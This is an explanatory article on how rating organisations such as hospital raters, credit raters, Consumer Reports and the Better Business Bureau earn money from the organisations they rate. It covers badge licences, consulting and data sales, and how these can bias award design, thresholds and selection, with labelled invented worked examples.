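# Conflicts of interest in rating businesses: badge licences, consulting and dependence on the organisations rated

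## How rating organisations earn money and when a payment is a conflict of interest

A rating organisation, or rater, publishes grades, scores or ranks of other organisations, called rated organisations. Hospitals get letter grades, universities get places in league tables, companies and governments that borrow by issuing bonds get credit ratings, and AI developers get scorecards. People use ratings because they cannot easily judge quality themselves, sometimes even after the fact. For example, a patient whose operation goes badly may never learn whether the surgeon was at fault.

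For more than a century, raters have disagreed about whom to charge. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economics of ratings, describe a bureau that American fire insurers founded in 1894. The bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, tested electrical devices for a fee. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors. In May 1936, the first issue of what became Consumer Reports compared milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings for its readers. It is now unusual for raters to charge readers.

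### Why readers seldom pay

A grade is short enough to pass on easily. Once one subscriber knows that a hospital got a B, that subscriber can tell others or a newspaper can print it, and nobody who hears it needs to buy the rating. People can even free-ride without seeing the rating. Dranove and Jin cite an argument by the economist Durbin that diners can look at the queue outside a well-reviewed restaurant instead of buying the guidebook. Bond investors can do much the same by looking at prices.

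A rater that charges readers collects less than the rating is worth to them. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) models a market in which investors pay for credit ratings. In the model, the market is efficient if something stops investors from using ratings without paying for them, and otherwise produces too little information. The large credit raters stopped charging investors around 1970, which a speaker at a Competition Policy International webinar attributed to "fears of the photocopy machine".

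The rated organisation is much easier to sell to. A good grade may be worth a lot to one hospital, the rater owns the logo the hospital wants on its billboard, and there are only a few thousand hospitals to invoice.

Consumer Reports, the American nonprofit that tests products, is the best-known exception. Subscriptions, newsstand and other sales brought in $208.3 million of its $244.4 million operating revenue in the year to May 2025, according to Consumer Reports' *Financials*. It can charge readers because it offers more than a grade. It evaluates more than two thousand products a year, and someone choosing a washing machine wants the whole comparison. Sales income has still fallen 11 per cent, before adjusting for inflation, from the $234.2 million that Nonprofit Quarterly reported for 2013. For decades the organisation forbade companies to mention its ratings in advertising, but in 2020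 it began a pilot in which manufacturers pay to display a "CR Recommended" mark. According to Mouseprint's *Consumer Reports Relaxes Its Non-Commercialization Policy* (2024), a spokesperson said the change was a way to reach consumers on the channels they now use, though falling sales seem a plausible second reason.

### Sources of income

Most raters live on some mixture of the following.

- Reader subscriptions. Readers pay for access to the ratings. Where the readers are investors and the ratings are credit ratings, the arrangement goes by the name investor-pays.
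- Fees for the rating itself. The rated organisation asks for an assessment and pays for it. In credit ratings this is issuer-pays, because the borrower that issues the bond pays the rater.
- Advertising. Companies pay to appear next to the ratings, and some of those companies may be rated organisations.
- Badge licences. A badge licence is a paid contract that lets a rated organisation use the rater's logo or award in its advertising. American hospitals can usually announce an award in a press release for nothing and pay only for marketing uses, at prices that run from a few thousand dollars a year to six figures.
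- Data sales. The rater sells the measurements behind its grades to insurers, researchers, or the rated organisations themselves, which want to know how they compare.
- Consulting. The rater advises rated organisations on how to improve. What a rater earns from a rated organisation for services other than the rating is non-rating revenue. The rating can serve as a shop window for it: an executive of Truven Health Analytics, which sold consulting to hospitals, said that its 100 Top Hospitals list earned nothing but gave the company "a lot of visibility".
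- Membership dues. Sometimes the members are buyers, such as employers who purchase health care. Sometimes they are the organisations under review.
- Grants and donations. Foundations and individuals give money, and courts occasionally do too: Consumer Reports' *Philanthropic Partnerships* lists money left over from class-action settlements among its sources.

Raters may also depend on the organisations they rate for data and access, which do not appear in the raters' accounts. Dranove and Jin point out that some raters, such as U.S. News & World Report, can work from public information, while others, such as the Leapfrog Group, need the rated organisation to take part. The Leapfrog Group is a nonprofit that large employers founded to rate hospitals on safety. Its hospital survey is voluntary, so a hospital that dislikes its results can stop answering. A hired evaluator, meaning a body that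 tests or reviews an AI developer under an agreement with that developer, paid or unpaid, is in a similar position. It may take no money and still need the developer's permission to see the system it is testing.

### Conflict of interest and bias

A rater has a conflict of interest when it gains from a result other than the accurate one. People fear that the conflict will bias its ratings, making them lean systematically in one direction. But a rater can have a conflict and publish unbiased ratings for decades, and serious bias can also arise without one. For example, a table of hospital death rates that ignores how sick the patients were will underrate the large teaching hospitals that admit the sickest, regardless of who paid for it.

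*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a National Academies chapter on medicine, distinguishes a professional's primary interest from secondary interests such as income. For a rater, the primary interest would be accuracy. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will get too much weight, whether or not it actually does. Earning income is acceptable in itself, since a rater has to pay its staff. Policies focus on money mainly because outsiders can count it, and the National Academies committee did not think money more corrupting than ambition or friendship.

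The National Academies committee rejected the common defence that a person's record answers an accusation of conflict of interest, partly because outsiders can rarely establish motives and partly because influence can work on people who do not notice it. It also observed that many professional decisions are close calls. Ratings often are too. Dranove and Jin report a finding by Kane and Staiger that the 95 per cent confidence interval around an American school's average test score is as wide as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the score distribution. With that much noise, a rater could slightly favour its customers for years without any one grade looking wrong.

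A payment creates a conflict of interest if the rater would lose it by giving an accurate bad grade. A reader would probably keep subscribing after such a grade, but a hospital that received one would have no badge to license. Badge licences are the clearest case of a conditional payment, meaning income that the rater receives only if the payer gets a good rating. Healthgrades, a company that rates hospitals, defended its fees in PBS NewsHour's *How Good Is Your Hospital?* (2013) by saying that "A hospital cannot buy an award, they must achieve it". Consumer Reports (2021) likewise stressed, when it announced its badge, that manufacturers can opt for the mark only after it has issued the rating. Both statements may well be true, and they answer the suspicion that a particular winner bought a particular prize. But the rule they describe, that an organisation must earn a good rating before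 it can license the badge, is also what makes the payment conditional. Consumer Reports' licences are also repeat business, since they tend to renew each year when it reviews the category again, according to Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024).

Consulting is harder to classify. The contract says nothing about the grade, but a client with a bad grade may not renew.

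Money from readers can create a conflict of interest, and money from other sources does not always do so. Large investors whose rules force them to sell a bond when it drops below a certain rating may prefer slow downgrades, which gives a rater that lives on their subscriptions a reason to delay. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification paid for by sellers can inform a market better than certification paid for by buyers, partly because a seller's decision to seek a certificate is itself informative.

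### Where bias can enter

A conflict of interest can most obviously distort the score of a single organisation. The rater might raise a hospital's grade from B to A, or a bond's rating by a notch (one step on a credit rating scale, for example from A to A+), because the organisation pays or might pay later. Dranove and Jin give the example of American garages that test cars' exhaust emissions. These garages can attract customers by being known for easy passes, and many motor vehicle departments respond by testing the inspectors anonymously.

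Bias can also enter through the design of the scheme, including the weights, the thresholds, the number of awards and the rules for imputation (filling in a missing measurement with an assigned value). Design can change results a great deal without anyone tampering with a score. In 2016 the star ratings of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, used much the same data as the U.S. News hospital rankings. Yet DeAngelis (2016) noted that teaching hospitals made up 60 per cent of the hospitals with one star and filled all 20 places on the U.S. News honour roll.

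A rater that sells badges has a financial reason to give more awards, because each extra winner is a potential customer. Kaiser Health News counted more than 1,600 American hospitals, a third of the total, that had won at least one distinction in 2012. The journalist Leys, in *Covering hospital ratings?*, suggested that licence fees could explain why raters give awards in so many categories. Another possible explanation is that hospitals are good at different things and patients have different needs, which is roughly what the rankings editor of U.S. News told Kaiser. A large number of awards is consistent with both explanations, so the count alone is weak evidence for either. Some theory also supports the suspicion about fees. In a model by Albano and Lizzeri that Dranove and Jin describe, a monopoly certifier that must charge everyone the same flat fee can blur its grades and earn as much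 as it would by setting prices according to quality.

A rater's choice of which organisations to rate and which results to publish can also mislead readers. Some American health plans gave quality data to the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which assesses them, but told it not to publish the results under their names. The plans that allowed publication had better quality on average, although the two groups overlapped. A reader who saw only the published results would have overestimated the quality of health plans in general.

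Selection can produce bias even when every rater is honest. In ratings shopping, an organisation asks several raters for an opinion and uses only the most favourable. Suppose three raters are each right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one notch. The highest of their three ratings is on average 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, of a notch too high, and the borrower shows that rating to investors. An unsolicited rating, which a rater publishes without a request from the rated organisation, is not subject to this selection. In contracts for reviews of AI developers, the term to look for is a redaction right, which lets the developer remove material from an evaluator's report before publication.

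Rated organisations can put pressure on a rater over publication even if they pay it nothing. The government planned to release Medicare's star ratings of hospitals in April 2016. Hospitals complained to Congress about the method, 60 senators asked for a delay, and the government released the ratings in July.

### What reputation and a published formula protect

Raters usually offer assurances that they would not risk their reputation for a fee and that anyone can read their formula.

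A published formula helps protect individual scores from favouritism. If the rater publishes its weights and uses public data, a hospital can recompute a rival's grade and detect a favour. The Leapfrog Group's *Frequently Asked Questions About The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* (2026) describes a scoring method that the organisation publishes in detail, with tools that let hospitals analyse their own grades. The check works only if outsiders can reproduce the result, and one of the hospitals' complaints in 2016 was that they could not reproduce Medicare's conclusions from its data and method. A published formula also gives almost no protection to the design or the selection, because a rater can publish a generous threshold as easily as a strict one, and outsiders cannot tell from the formula why the rater chose it.

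Reputation could in principle protect the design and the selection as well as the individual score, but only to the extent that outsiders can see the failure. The protection is strongest where later events test the score, as when a bond with a top rating defaults. It is weaker for the design, because readers may notice that everyone wins something but cannot say how many winners there should be. It is very weak for the selection, because hardly anyone notices a missing grade.

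The history of credit ratings suggests that concern for reputation can restrain conflicts of interest for a long time under the right conditions. White (2009), in *Statement of Lawrence J. White*, told a US Senate committee that the issuer-pays model, in which bond issuers pay for their own ratings, ran for some three decades before serious problems arose. He credited the raters' concern for their long-run reputations and the large number and transparency of bond issuers. With so many issuers, no single one could do a rater much damage by leaving.

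A rater's incentives also depend on whose good opinion it needs. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that sellers pay. The certifier's profit first rises with its reputation for accuracy and then falls, because accuracy attracts good sellers but, beyond some point, drives weaker ones away. Past that point, concern for its reputation gives the certifier a reason to become less accurate.

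### Tracing a rater's income

Not all raters disclose their prices. A Healthgrades vice-president confirmed to Leys in 2014 that the company charged hospitals licence fees, agreed that the sums were "a lot", and refused to say more. Most of the information can still be found in other sources.

1. Start with tax filings. Most American nonprofits file a Form 990 each year, and databases such as ProPublica's *Leap Frog Group* page set out the income by type. Consumer Reports' *Financial reports* page has the organisation's own filings next to its audited accounts, and the charity offices of several US states hold copies for the nonprofits that register with them. Read the individual lines as well as the headings. In the Leapfrog filing that Siviq's *Leap Frog Group* page reproduces, for example, more than half of "contributions and grants" consists of membership dues. Companies do not file a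 Form 990, so for them the later steps matter more.
2. Look for price lists on pages that address the rated organisations rather than the public. Consumer Reports' *License the CR Recommended Mark* gave prices for the 2020 pilot, from $7,500 to $10,000 per model for six months. Some raters have no list to find: CHOICE, an Australian consumer nonprofit, negotiates its licence fees case by case.
3. Get the award kit, the package of material that a rater offers to winners. Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?* page offers hospitals a template press release and, directly after it, information on licensing.
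4. Read the advertising rules, which show where free use ends and paid use begins. Under Consumer Reports' *No Commercial Use Policy*, a company may link to current free content in neutral language, while use of the recommendation mark requires a licence.
5. Search the procurement portals of public hospitals and universities, or simply ask them, since they spend public money. U.S. News would not tell Leys its prices. University of Iowa Hospitals told him quickly that it had paid U.S. News $39,375 in the previous year and $172,125 over five years.
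6. Check court records. A lawsuit can bring out contracts, prices and internal messages that a rater would otherwise keep confidential.

### Three measures of dependence

Write T for the rater's total income in a year. Let R be the part that comes from rated organisations, C the part that the rater receives only if the payer gets a good rating, and L the part that comes from the largest single payer, counting all organisations under one owner as one payer. Then:

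- rated share = R / T
- conditional share = C / T
- largest-payer share = L / T

In this invented example, a rater grades hospitals on a budget of $8 million and gives awards to 240 of them each year. Half of the winners buy a badge licence for $15,000 each.

| Source (invented figures, $ million) | Income | From rated organisations | Conditional on a good rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge licences (120 at $15,000) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
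| Consulting for hospitals | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Data sales | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Advertising | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Membership dues from employers | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader subscriptions | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grant from one foundation | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The rated share is 4.0 / 8.0, or 50 per cent, and the conditional share is 1.8 / 8.0, or 22.5 per cent. The largest payer is the foundation, with 25 per cent, but the rater does not grade foundations, so the largest rated payer matters too. If one hospital chain owned 20 of the licensed hospitals, which together pay $0.3 million, and also bought $0.5 million of consulting, it would provide $0.8 million, or 10 per cent of income. That total would not appear on any single line of the accounts.

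These shares indicate different risks. If the rater lifts one undeserving independent hospital over the award threshold, it can expect to earn $7,500 (an even chance of selling a $15,000 licence). That is less than a tenth of one per cent of its income, so it has little financial reason to falsify that grade. If it lowers the threshold so that 320 hospitals win instead of 240, and half of them still buy, it sells 40 more licences and earns another $600,000, or 7.5 per cent of income, even though every score is calculated correctly. A high conditional share is therefore mainly a reason to examine the award's design. A high largest-payer share is a reason to examine individual scores, because one accurate but unwelcome set of grades for the chain could put $0.8 million at risk. The rated share is less specific. It gives the most the rater could lose if the hospitals as a group opposed it, for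 instance over a new measure that they all disliked.

Rating organisations' accounts often lack the detail needed to work out the conditional share. The summary accounts of Consumer Reports, for example, have no separate line for licence fees.

The measures also count income, although the surplus left after costs may matter more. A licence costs little to supply, whereas most consulting income goes on wages. If the invented rater keeps 80 cents of every licence dollar and 10 cents of every consulting dollar, licences contribute $1.44 million towards the cost of producing the ratings and consulting contributes $0.14 million. The measures also leave out the data and access that hospitals give the rater. If half the hospitals stopped returning the rater's questionnaire but kept paying for everything else, all three shares would stay the same even though the rater had lost half of its survey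 data.

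## Charging hospitals and other winners to display an award

American hospitals are the best-documented buyers of badge licences, and many advertise with awards. *Limited Use of Price and Quality Advertising Among American Hospitals* found that 222 of 474 hospitals (46.8 per cent) mentioned awards in their advertising.

### How a hospital licenses a badge

The Leapfrog Group's licence for its Hospital Safety Grade is a fairly typical example, and much of its content is public.

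1. Leapfrog grades nearly 3,000 hospitals from A to F and publishes the grades on a free website, according to Leapfrog Group's *Terms of Use for the Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade*. Hospitals do not pay for the grade.
2. Each hospital sees its grade in a preview before publication and has a short period in which to report errors.
3. A hospital with an A may announce it in a press release at no charge.
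4. If the hospital wants the "A" logo on a billboard, in a paid advertisement or on its own walls, it must sign a licence agreement, which Leapfrog sells through an outside agency, according to Leapfrog Group's *Licensure & Permissions* page.
5. The licence covers one hospital and a stated grading cycle. The logo carries a date stamp that the hospital may not remove, and a hospital chain may not use the logo for sister hospitals without licences of their own.
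6. To advertise the next grade, the hospital needs another A and another licence.

U.S. News sells a similar yearly agreement. Cleveland Clinic's covers digital, print, television and radio, according to Ragan's *Should hospitals pay to promote a U.S. News & World Report award?*. Keck Medical Center warns staff on its *U.S. News & World Report* page that misusing the badge could bring financial penalties.

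A licensed hospital pays partly for artwork and partly for permission to state the fact that it received a grade. The American trademark doctrine of nominative fair use often allows people to use a name to refer to the thing it names. Under Leapfrog's terms, users of its website give up that defence and agree not to cite the grade without written permission. A court might not enforce the waiver against a hospital that printed "Leapfrog gave us an A" in an advertisement, but few marketing departments would risk a legal dispute over it.

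### Reported prices

Clark (2012) obtained Leapfrog's first price list (*Leapfrog's 'License Fees' for Promoting Hospital Scores Rankle*), and Gold (2017) reported a later price range (*Amid Increasing Competition, Hospitals Fret Over Ratings*). Most other known prices come from hospitals that talked to journalists, as in KFF Health News' *Looking For D.C.'s Best Hospitals?* (2013). The figure for Children's Mercy, a Kansas City hospital, comes from a local television report that Healthcare Dive summarised.

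| Rater | Price | Payer or recipient of the quote | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog | $5,000 up to 300 beds, $12,500 above | Any hospital with an A | 2012 | Clark |
| Healthgrades | $30,000 (quote) | A hospital in Colorado | Before 2013 | KFF Health News |
| Healthgrades | $145,000 (quote) | NYU Langone, New York | By 2013 | KFF Health News |
| U.S. News | $70,000 | MedStar, a chain of ten hospitals | 2013 | KFF Health News |
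| U.S. News | $42,000 a year | Children's Mercy, Kansas City | Probably 2014 | Healthcare Dive |
| Leapfrog | $5,500 to $17,600, by size | Any hospital with an A | 2017 | Gold |

The $42,000 figure is close to the $39,375 that University of Iowa Hospitals paid U.S. News at about the same time. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office later cited the $42,000 figure when investigating U.S. News's payments from hospitals. MedStar seems to have paid much less per hospital, at $7,000 each if its contract covered all ten.

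Leapfrog charges hospitals for the licence according to their size, although a logo costs the same to supply to a hospital with 50 beds as to one with 900. This suggests that it sets the price by what a hospital can afford or expects to gain. Between 2012 and 2017, its top price rose by 41 per cent and its bottom price by 10 per cent.

These prices are old, and no newer price for a hospital badge seems to be public. Leapfrog refers hospitals to its licensing agency, and the Lown Institute, which also offers badges, gives quotes on request. Some contracts may also prevent hospitals from disclosing what they pay. The University of Kansas Hospital said its agreement with U.S. News barred it from revealing the fee, while Children's Mercy said it was allowed to. In Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals pay to use U.S. News 'Best Hospitals' logo*, Suzanne Discenza, a professor of healthcare administration,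 argued that secrecy about fees can raise public doubts even if the money has no influence.

Not every rater charges. On its *WebMD Choice Awards* page, WebMD Ignite invites winning hospitals to license their badges for free, though the badges may still help advertise the company's other services to hospitals.

Raters of consumer products sell licences too. As of 2017 Consumer Reports took no money from hospitals for displaying its ratings, but it now licenses its mark to manufacturers. The top price in its 2020 pilot was equivalent to $20,000 per model for a year's use. At that price, Consumer Reports would need to license about 120 models for a full year to earn 1 per cent of its recent operating revenue, so it has less reason than most hospital raters to care how many products win. But a manufacturer with a dozen recommended models could still be a sizeable customer.

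### What a licensed hospital may say

Healthgrades' *Advertising Guidelines* (2017) require a hospital to submit every use of a rating, including in internal communications, to the company before publication. The guidelines allow a hospital to say that it "achieved" or "received" a distinction, but not that it "won" or "earned" one. A hospital with the Patient Safety Excellence Award may not call itself "safer" or the "safest hospital".

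Many of these rules protect readers. A hospital may not use an award for prostate surgery in an advertisement for heart surgery. If it has five stars for stroke deaths during the stay but one star when the count includes the following 30 days, it may not call itself five-star rated for stroke. Raters have good reason to police such claims. Truven, which did not license its 100 Top Hospitals list, found hospital chains advertising all their hospitals as winners when only one had made the list.

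Other rules mostly help the customer. Healthgrades prohibits a hospital from citing competitors' Healthgrades ratings, as did its *Advertising Guidelines* (2013). (Awards from other raters are allowed if the hospital lists them all in alphabetical order and treats them equally.) Leapfrog's 2012 licence likewise gave no right to publish other hospitals' scores. The ban prevents fair comparisons as well as unfair ones, so a patient who sees the advertisement cannot tell whether a nearby hospital did equally well. The ban also suits the rater, because a hospital with a bad grade this year may be a customer next year and would not want that grade on a rival's billboard. A hospital may still make a flattering comparison by claiming to be the only recipient in its state or region, if that is true and Healthgrades approves.

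The time limits are also generous. A hospital that received a cardiac award in 2016 and 2017 but lost it in 2018 could keep advertising the old award for another two years. The advertisement had to show the award year, but someone driving past a billboard may not notice it. The 2017 guidelines even allowed a hospital with the bariatric surgery award for 2015 and 2017 to advertise itself as a recipient for 2016.

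Hospitals can also choose which rater's badge to license, so ratings shopping can happen after the ratings are published. Raters disagree often enough that a mediocre hospital has a fair chance of finding a good rating to advertise. *Hospital Rating Organizations' Quality and Patient Safety Scores* compared Leapfrog's grades with Medicare's stars, both on five-step scales, in a sample of 2,384 hospitals in 2023. The two ratings differed for 70 per cent of hospitals, and by at least two steps for 25 per cent. Ten years earlier, Consumer Reports gave its highest safety score in Washington to United Medical Center, which had a D from Leapfrog.

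### How licence income depends on the number of winners

Consider an invented rater that grades 3,000 hospitals and gives 30 per cent of them an A. If 40 per cent of those 900 winners buy a licence at $10,000, the rater sells 360 licences and earns $3.6 million. In general,

licence income = N × a × b × p

where N is the number of graded hospitals, a is the share that gets an A, b is the share of winners that buy and p is the price. The 30 per cent is realistic, since Leapfrog gave an A to 688 of the 2,384 hospitals in the 2023 comparison, or 29 per cent. The 40 per cent is a guess.

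Now the rater moves the cut-off so that 35 per cent of hospitals get an A. If b and p stay the same, it sells 420 licences and earns $4.2 million, $0.6 million more than before. Each further percentage point adds $120,000, and the rater's costs hardly change.

In practice b would probably fall, because an A is worth less to a hospital whose neighbours all have one. Suppose b drops by 0.8 percentage points for every point a rises, so that b = 0.64 − 0.8a.

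| Share with an A | Share of winners that buy | Licences sold | Income ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 360 | 3.60 |
| 35% | 36% | 378 | 3.78 |
| 40% | 32% | 384 | 3.84 |
| 50% | 24% | 360 | 3.60 |

On this assumption, raising the share of hospitals with an A from 30 to 35 per cent adds only $0.18 million to the rater's income, which peaks at 40 per cent. Above that, the rater would earn more by being stricter, so the financial pressure to lower the threshold has a limit and may be weaker than in the simple calculation. The limit depends on how much hospitals value an exclusive award. A rater can learn this from its own sales, but outsiders have to guess.

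A rater can get round the limit by adding categories. If it gives ten specialty awards, each to the top 10 per cent of hospitals, every winner can truthfully say it is in the top tenth. If results in the ten specialties were independent, about 65 per cent of hospitals (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would win at least one award. The true share would be lower, because good hospitals tend to win several awards and small ones do not offer every specialty, but it would be well above 10 per cent. KFF Health News reported that two-thirds of hospitals in the Washington area had a distinction from at least one major rater.

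Yearly renewal also gives the rater a reason to publish new awards every year, whether or not quality has changed enough to measure, and to prefer that existing customers keep winning. Suppose that 80 per cent of last year's buyers would buy again if they won again, while only 20 per cent of first-time winners would buy. Each time a newcomer displaces a past buyer, the rater loses $6,000 in expected income. The rater could reduce turnover without favouring any particular hospital by averaging several years of data. Averaging is also good statistical practice, so an outsider would find it hard to tell why the rater chose it. In a Commonwealth Fund study that KFF Health News described, only 46 per cent of the hospitals that Thomson Reuters ranked as top performers in 2008 had also been winners in 2007, and hospital quality is unlikely to have changed that fast.

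### Whether raters have multiplied their awards

Healthgrades' 2017 guidelines list 76 distinctions: 5 hospital-wide awards, 19 specialty excellence awards, 13 lists of best hospitals by specialty, and 39 procedures or conditions for which a hospital could advertise five stars. The company has since dropped some awards and added others. Healthgrades' *Recognizing Outstanding Care* (2025) announced specialty excellence awards in 16 areas, three fewer than in 2017, alongside outpatient awards and state rankings in 18 areas, neither of which the 2017 guidelines include.

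U.S. News has become slightly more selective. It recognised 738 hospitals for national or regional excellence in 2013. TechTarget's *U.S. News unveils this year's best hospitals quality rankings* lists 152 national and 504 regional winners for 2025-26, a total of 656, or 11 per cent fewer. The share of hospitals getting an A or a B from Leapfrog rose slightly, from about half in its first release in 2012 to 56 per cent in the 2023 sample. This is weak evidence of Leapfrog's motives, because hospitals may have become safer and the two sets of hospitals are not identical.

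The Lown Institute, an American think tank, is a critic of mainstream rankings. It grades hospitals on what it calls social responsibility, including chief executives' pay and spending on the local community. It often points out how badly famous hospitals do. In Lown Institute's *How did the 2025 US News best hospitals perform*, only four of the 20 best hospitals on the U.S. News list got an A. Hospitals do not apply or pay to appear in Lown's index, and anyone can download the grades for free, but Lown also sells badges.

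An earlier edition of Lown Institute's *Award Kit* offered hospitals two kinds of badge on each of 14 metrics, one for an A grade and one for a place in the top five. The *2026-27 Award Kit* offers five kinds on each of 13 metrics: an A grade, first in the state, top five in the state, first in the nation and top ten in the nation. The number of possible badges has gone from 28 to 65, and Lown did not need to raise any hospital's score to increase it. In a state with few hospitals, a place in the top five may not mean much. Lown urges hospitals in the kit to use badges to "leverage your competitive advantage", as any commercial rater would. Lown may well use the income to pay for work that nobody else would fund, but it can still earn more by offering more badges, whatever its mission.

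### The raters' defence

Raters have a good answer to the charge that hospitals buy their grades. The Leapfrog Group calculates and publishes its grades before it sells any licences to display them. A hospital with an A keeps it without buying a licence, can announce it to the press and appears on the website exactly like a hospital that pays. Leapfrog also publishes all the data and calculations behind its grades, and argues that this makes it "virtually impossible" to bias the result for any one hospital. Experts at Johns Hopkins University develop the method, an outside panel reviews it, and hospitals may not sit on Leapfrog's board.

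Leapfrog's conduct supports the argument. Half of the hospitals in its first release got a C, D or F, and a rater trying to win customers would be unlikely to give so many low grades. In 2017 it gave a C to Saint Anthony Hospital in Chicago, which had celebrated its A grades for two years, and the hospital sued for defamation.

The fee can also be defended on the grounds that someone has to pay for a rating that the public reads for free. Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, told Clark that Leapfrog had considered banning commercial use altogether but did not want to discourage advertising, because it wanted hospitals to compete on safety. She called the suggestion of a conflict of interest "absurd" and asked whether people reject a Gallup poll because Gallup collected the data.

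The Gallup comparison does not quite work, because Gallup would also have a conflict of interest if only the leading candidate could buy the right to advertise the poll. But the rest of the defence is convincing about individual scores. In the invented example, one undeserved A brings in an expected $4,000, which is little reward for a favour that a rival hospital could detect.

Calculating scores before selling licences does little to keep sales from influencing the design of an award scheme, because the rater can roughly forecast from last year's sales what a new threshold or category will earn. Publishing the formula does not explain why the rater chose a particular cut-off. Hospitals' freedom not to buy does not protect the design either, since the rater needs only some of the winners to pay. An outside expert panel could protect it if the panel set the thresholds and the number of awards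 without seeing sales figures. Someone assessing a rater should therefore ask who makes those two decisions and what they know about licence income.

### The Better Business Bureau's points for members

A rater can also openly include payment in its scoring formula. The Better Business Bureau, a network of American nonprofits that grades local firms, introduced letter grades in 2009. Firms that paid dues and accepted its standards became "accredited", which earned them four extra points on a 90-point scale, enough to turn an A-minus into an A (Gura, 2010, *Internet rating sites move in on Better Business Bureau*). Only accredited firms could get an A-plus, according to ABC7 News.

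A Bureau spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Better Business Bureau says it will change its rating system* (2010) that the Bureau had never hidden the points it gave accredited firms, and that these firms deserved the points because the Bureau vetted them and they agreed to uphold its standards. A firm's willingness to undergo checks could be evidence that it is trustworthy, but only if the checks are real. Critics in Los Angeles paid dues for invented companies, including one named after Hamas, which the Bureau accepted and graded A-minus.

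The owner of a party-entertainment company in Whittier, California, said that her grade went from C-minus to A-plus within 24 hours of a $395 payment. That is eight steps on the usual scale of letter grades, and the official four-point bonus was worth about one step, so it cannot explain most of the jump. Joining may have helped in other ways, since some business owners said they could hardly see or answer complaints against them unless they paid. The local bureau may also have regraded her generously.

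In November 2010 the Bureau agreed to stop awarding points for paying dues, after pressure from Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal. His office welcomed the change in *Attorney General Announces BBB To Stop Awarding Ratings For Cash* (2010), but warned that the Bureau still lacked the resources to verify much of what firms told it. The Bureau later expelled its Los Angeles chapter over the "pay to play" allegations, according to East Idaho News' *Better Business Bureau Gives Itself an 'F' in Los Angeles*. The head of the south-east Florida bureau told Pro Remodeler that most of its A and A-plus firms were now unaccredited. This confirms that firms can get a top grade without paying, but it doesn't show that they are as likely to get one as accredited firms, because that depends on how many unaccredited firms the bureau grades.

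Openness did not stop the Bureau from adopting the rule, but it made the rule easy to attack because critics could name the four points and demand their removal. A hospital that suspects a rater of setting a threshold to increase sales has nothing as specific to challenge.

### Studies of paying and non-paying organisations

No published study appears to compare the ratings of hospitals that buy badge licences with those of hospitals that do not. The closest study, *The Influence of Paid Memberships on Physician Rating Websites*, examined Jameda, a German site where patients rate doctors and doctors can pay for better profiles. Paying members' profiles looked more attractive to prospective patients on every measure analysed, and with one exception the advantage grew with the level of membership. The study observed doctors at one point in time, so it cannot show whether paying improved the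 ratings or whether popular, well-organised doctors are more likely to pay. Jameda's ratings also come from patients, whereas Leapfrog and Healthgrades calculate theirs from data.

A simple comparison of hospitals with and without badge licences would be even harder to interpret, because only winners can buy a badge. Hospitals with licences would have better grades even if the rater were honest. They are probably also richer than average, which complicates the comparison further. *Characterization of US Hospital Advertising and Association With Hospital Performance, 2008-2016* found that hospitals that advertised were more financially stable than those that did not, but did no better on public quality measures.

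A better study would compare hospitals with the same underlying measurements in one year and check whether those that had bought a licence the year before got higher grades. Raters do not normally publish lists of licence holders, but researchers could assemble a partial one from the logos on hospitals' websites and billboards. If a rater's formula is public, they could also recalculate each grade and look for unexplained differences. To test whether charging affects how a rater designs its ratings, researchers could check whether it lowered its thresholds or added categories after it began to charge, and compare it with Medicare, which sells no badges. There are so few hospital raters that this second test could only be suggestive.

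## Selling consulting and data to the organisations being rated

Consulting fees do not depend on the grade, so the conflict of interest they create looks weaker than the one that badge licences create. Researchers know more about the consulting conflict, though, because Russian procurement law and an Indian disclosure rule have let them see who paid whom. Clients tend to get better ratings, but it is much harder to establish why.

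### Five reasons a client's rating may rise

Suppose a university's place in a ranking depends partly on how many academic staff it has per student. The university buys consulting from the ranker, and two years later its score has risen. The rise has at least five possible explanations.

- Favour. The ranker's staff accept a doubtful staff count that they would have queried from a university that buys nothing.
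- Coaching on the formula. The consultant points out that the staff-student ratio carries a fifth of the total weight and is cheaper to change than research citations.
- Help with reporting. The consultant notices that the university has left out staff whom the rules allow it to count. The new figure may be more accurate than the old one, or less.
- Real improvement. The university takes the advice and hires lecturers.
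- Self-selection. The university was rising anyway. An ambitious new rector may hire lecturers and buy consulting in the same year, without either causing the other.

A ranker can favour its clients without meaning to. Chirikov (2021), in *Does Conflict of Interest Distort Global University Rankings?*, borrows an explanation from research on auditors. Honest auditors are biased towards a client when the rules leave room for interpretation, when they are approving figures that the client prepared, and when they hope for more of the client's business. All three conditions apply when a ranker checks a client university's staff numbers.

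Selling data raises similar problems. A university that pays for a ranker's analytics can see which indicators lower its rank and how its competitors score on them, which amounts to coaching even without a consultant.

Coaching misleads a reader comparing two universities almost as much as favouritism does, because it raises the client's rating above that of an equally good university that did not pay. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because keeping consultants away from the staff who do the rating might prevent favouritism, but clients would still get the coaching.

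Different evidence bears on each explanation.

| Explanation | Other raters' results for the client | Independent records and later outcomes | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | No change | Worse than the grade implies | Score the same data again without names |
| Coaching | Little change, unless the formulas are alike | Better only on what the formula counts | See whether the gains are in cheap, heavily weighted measures |
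| Help with reporting | Little change, unless the forms are alike | No change in the facts | Compare the figures submitted with official ones |
| Real improvement | Better, perhaps after a delay | Better | See whether the gains begin after the work and last |
| Self-selection | Better | Better, starting before the contract | Look at the trend before the first payment |

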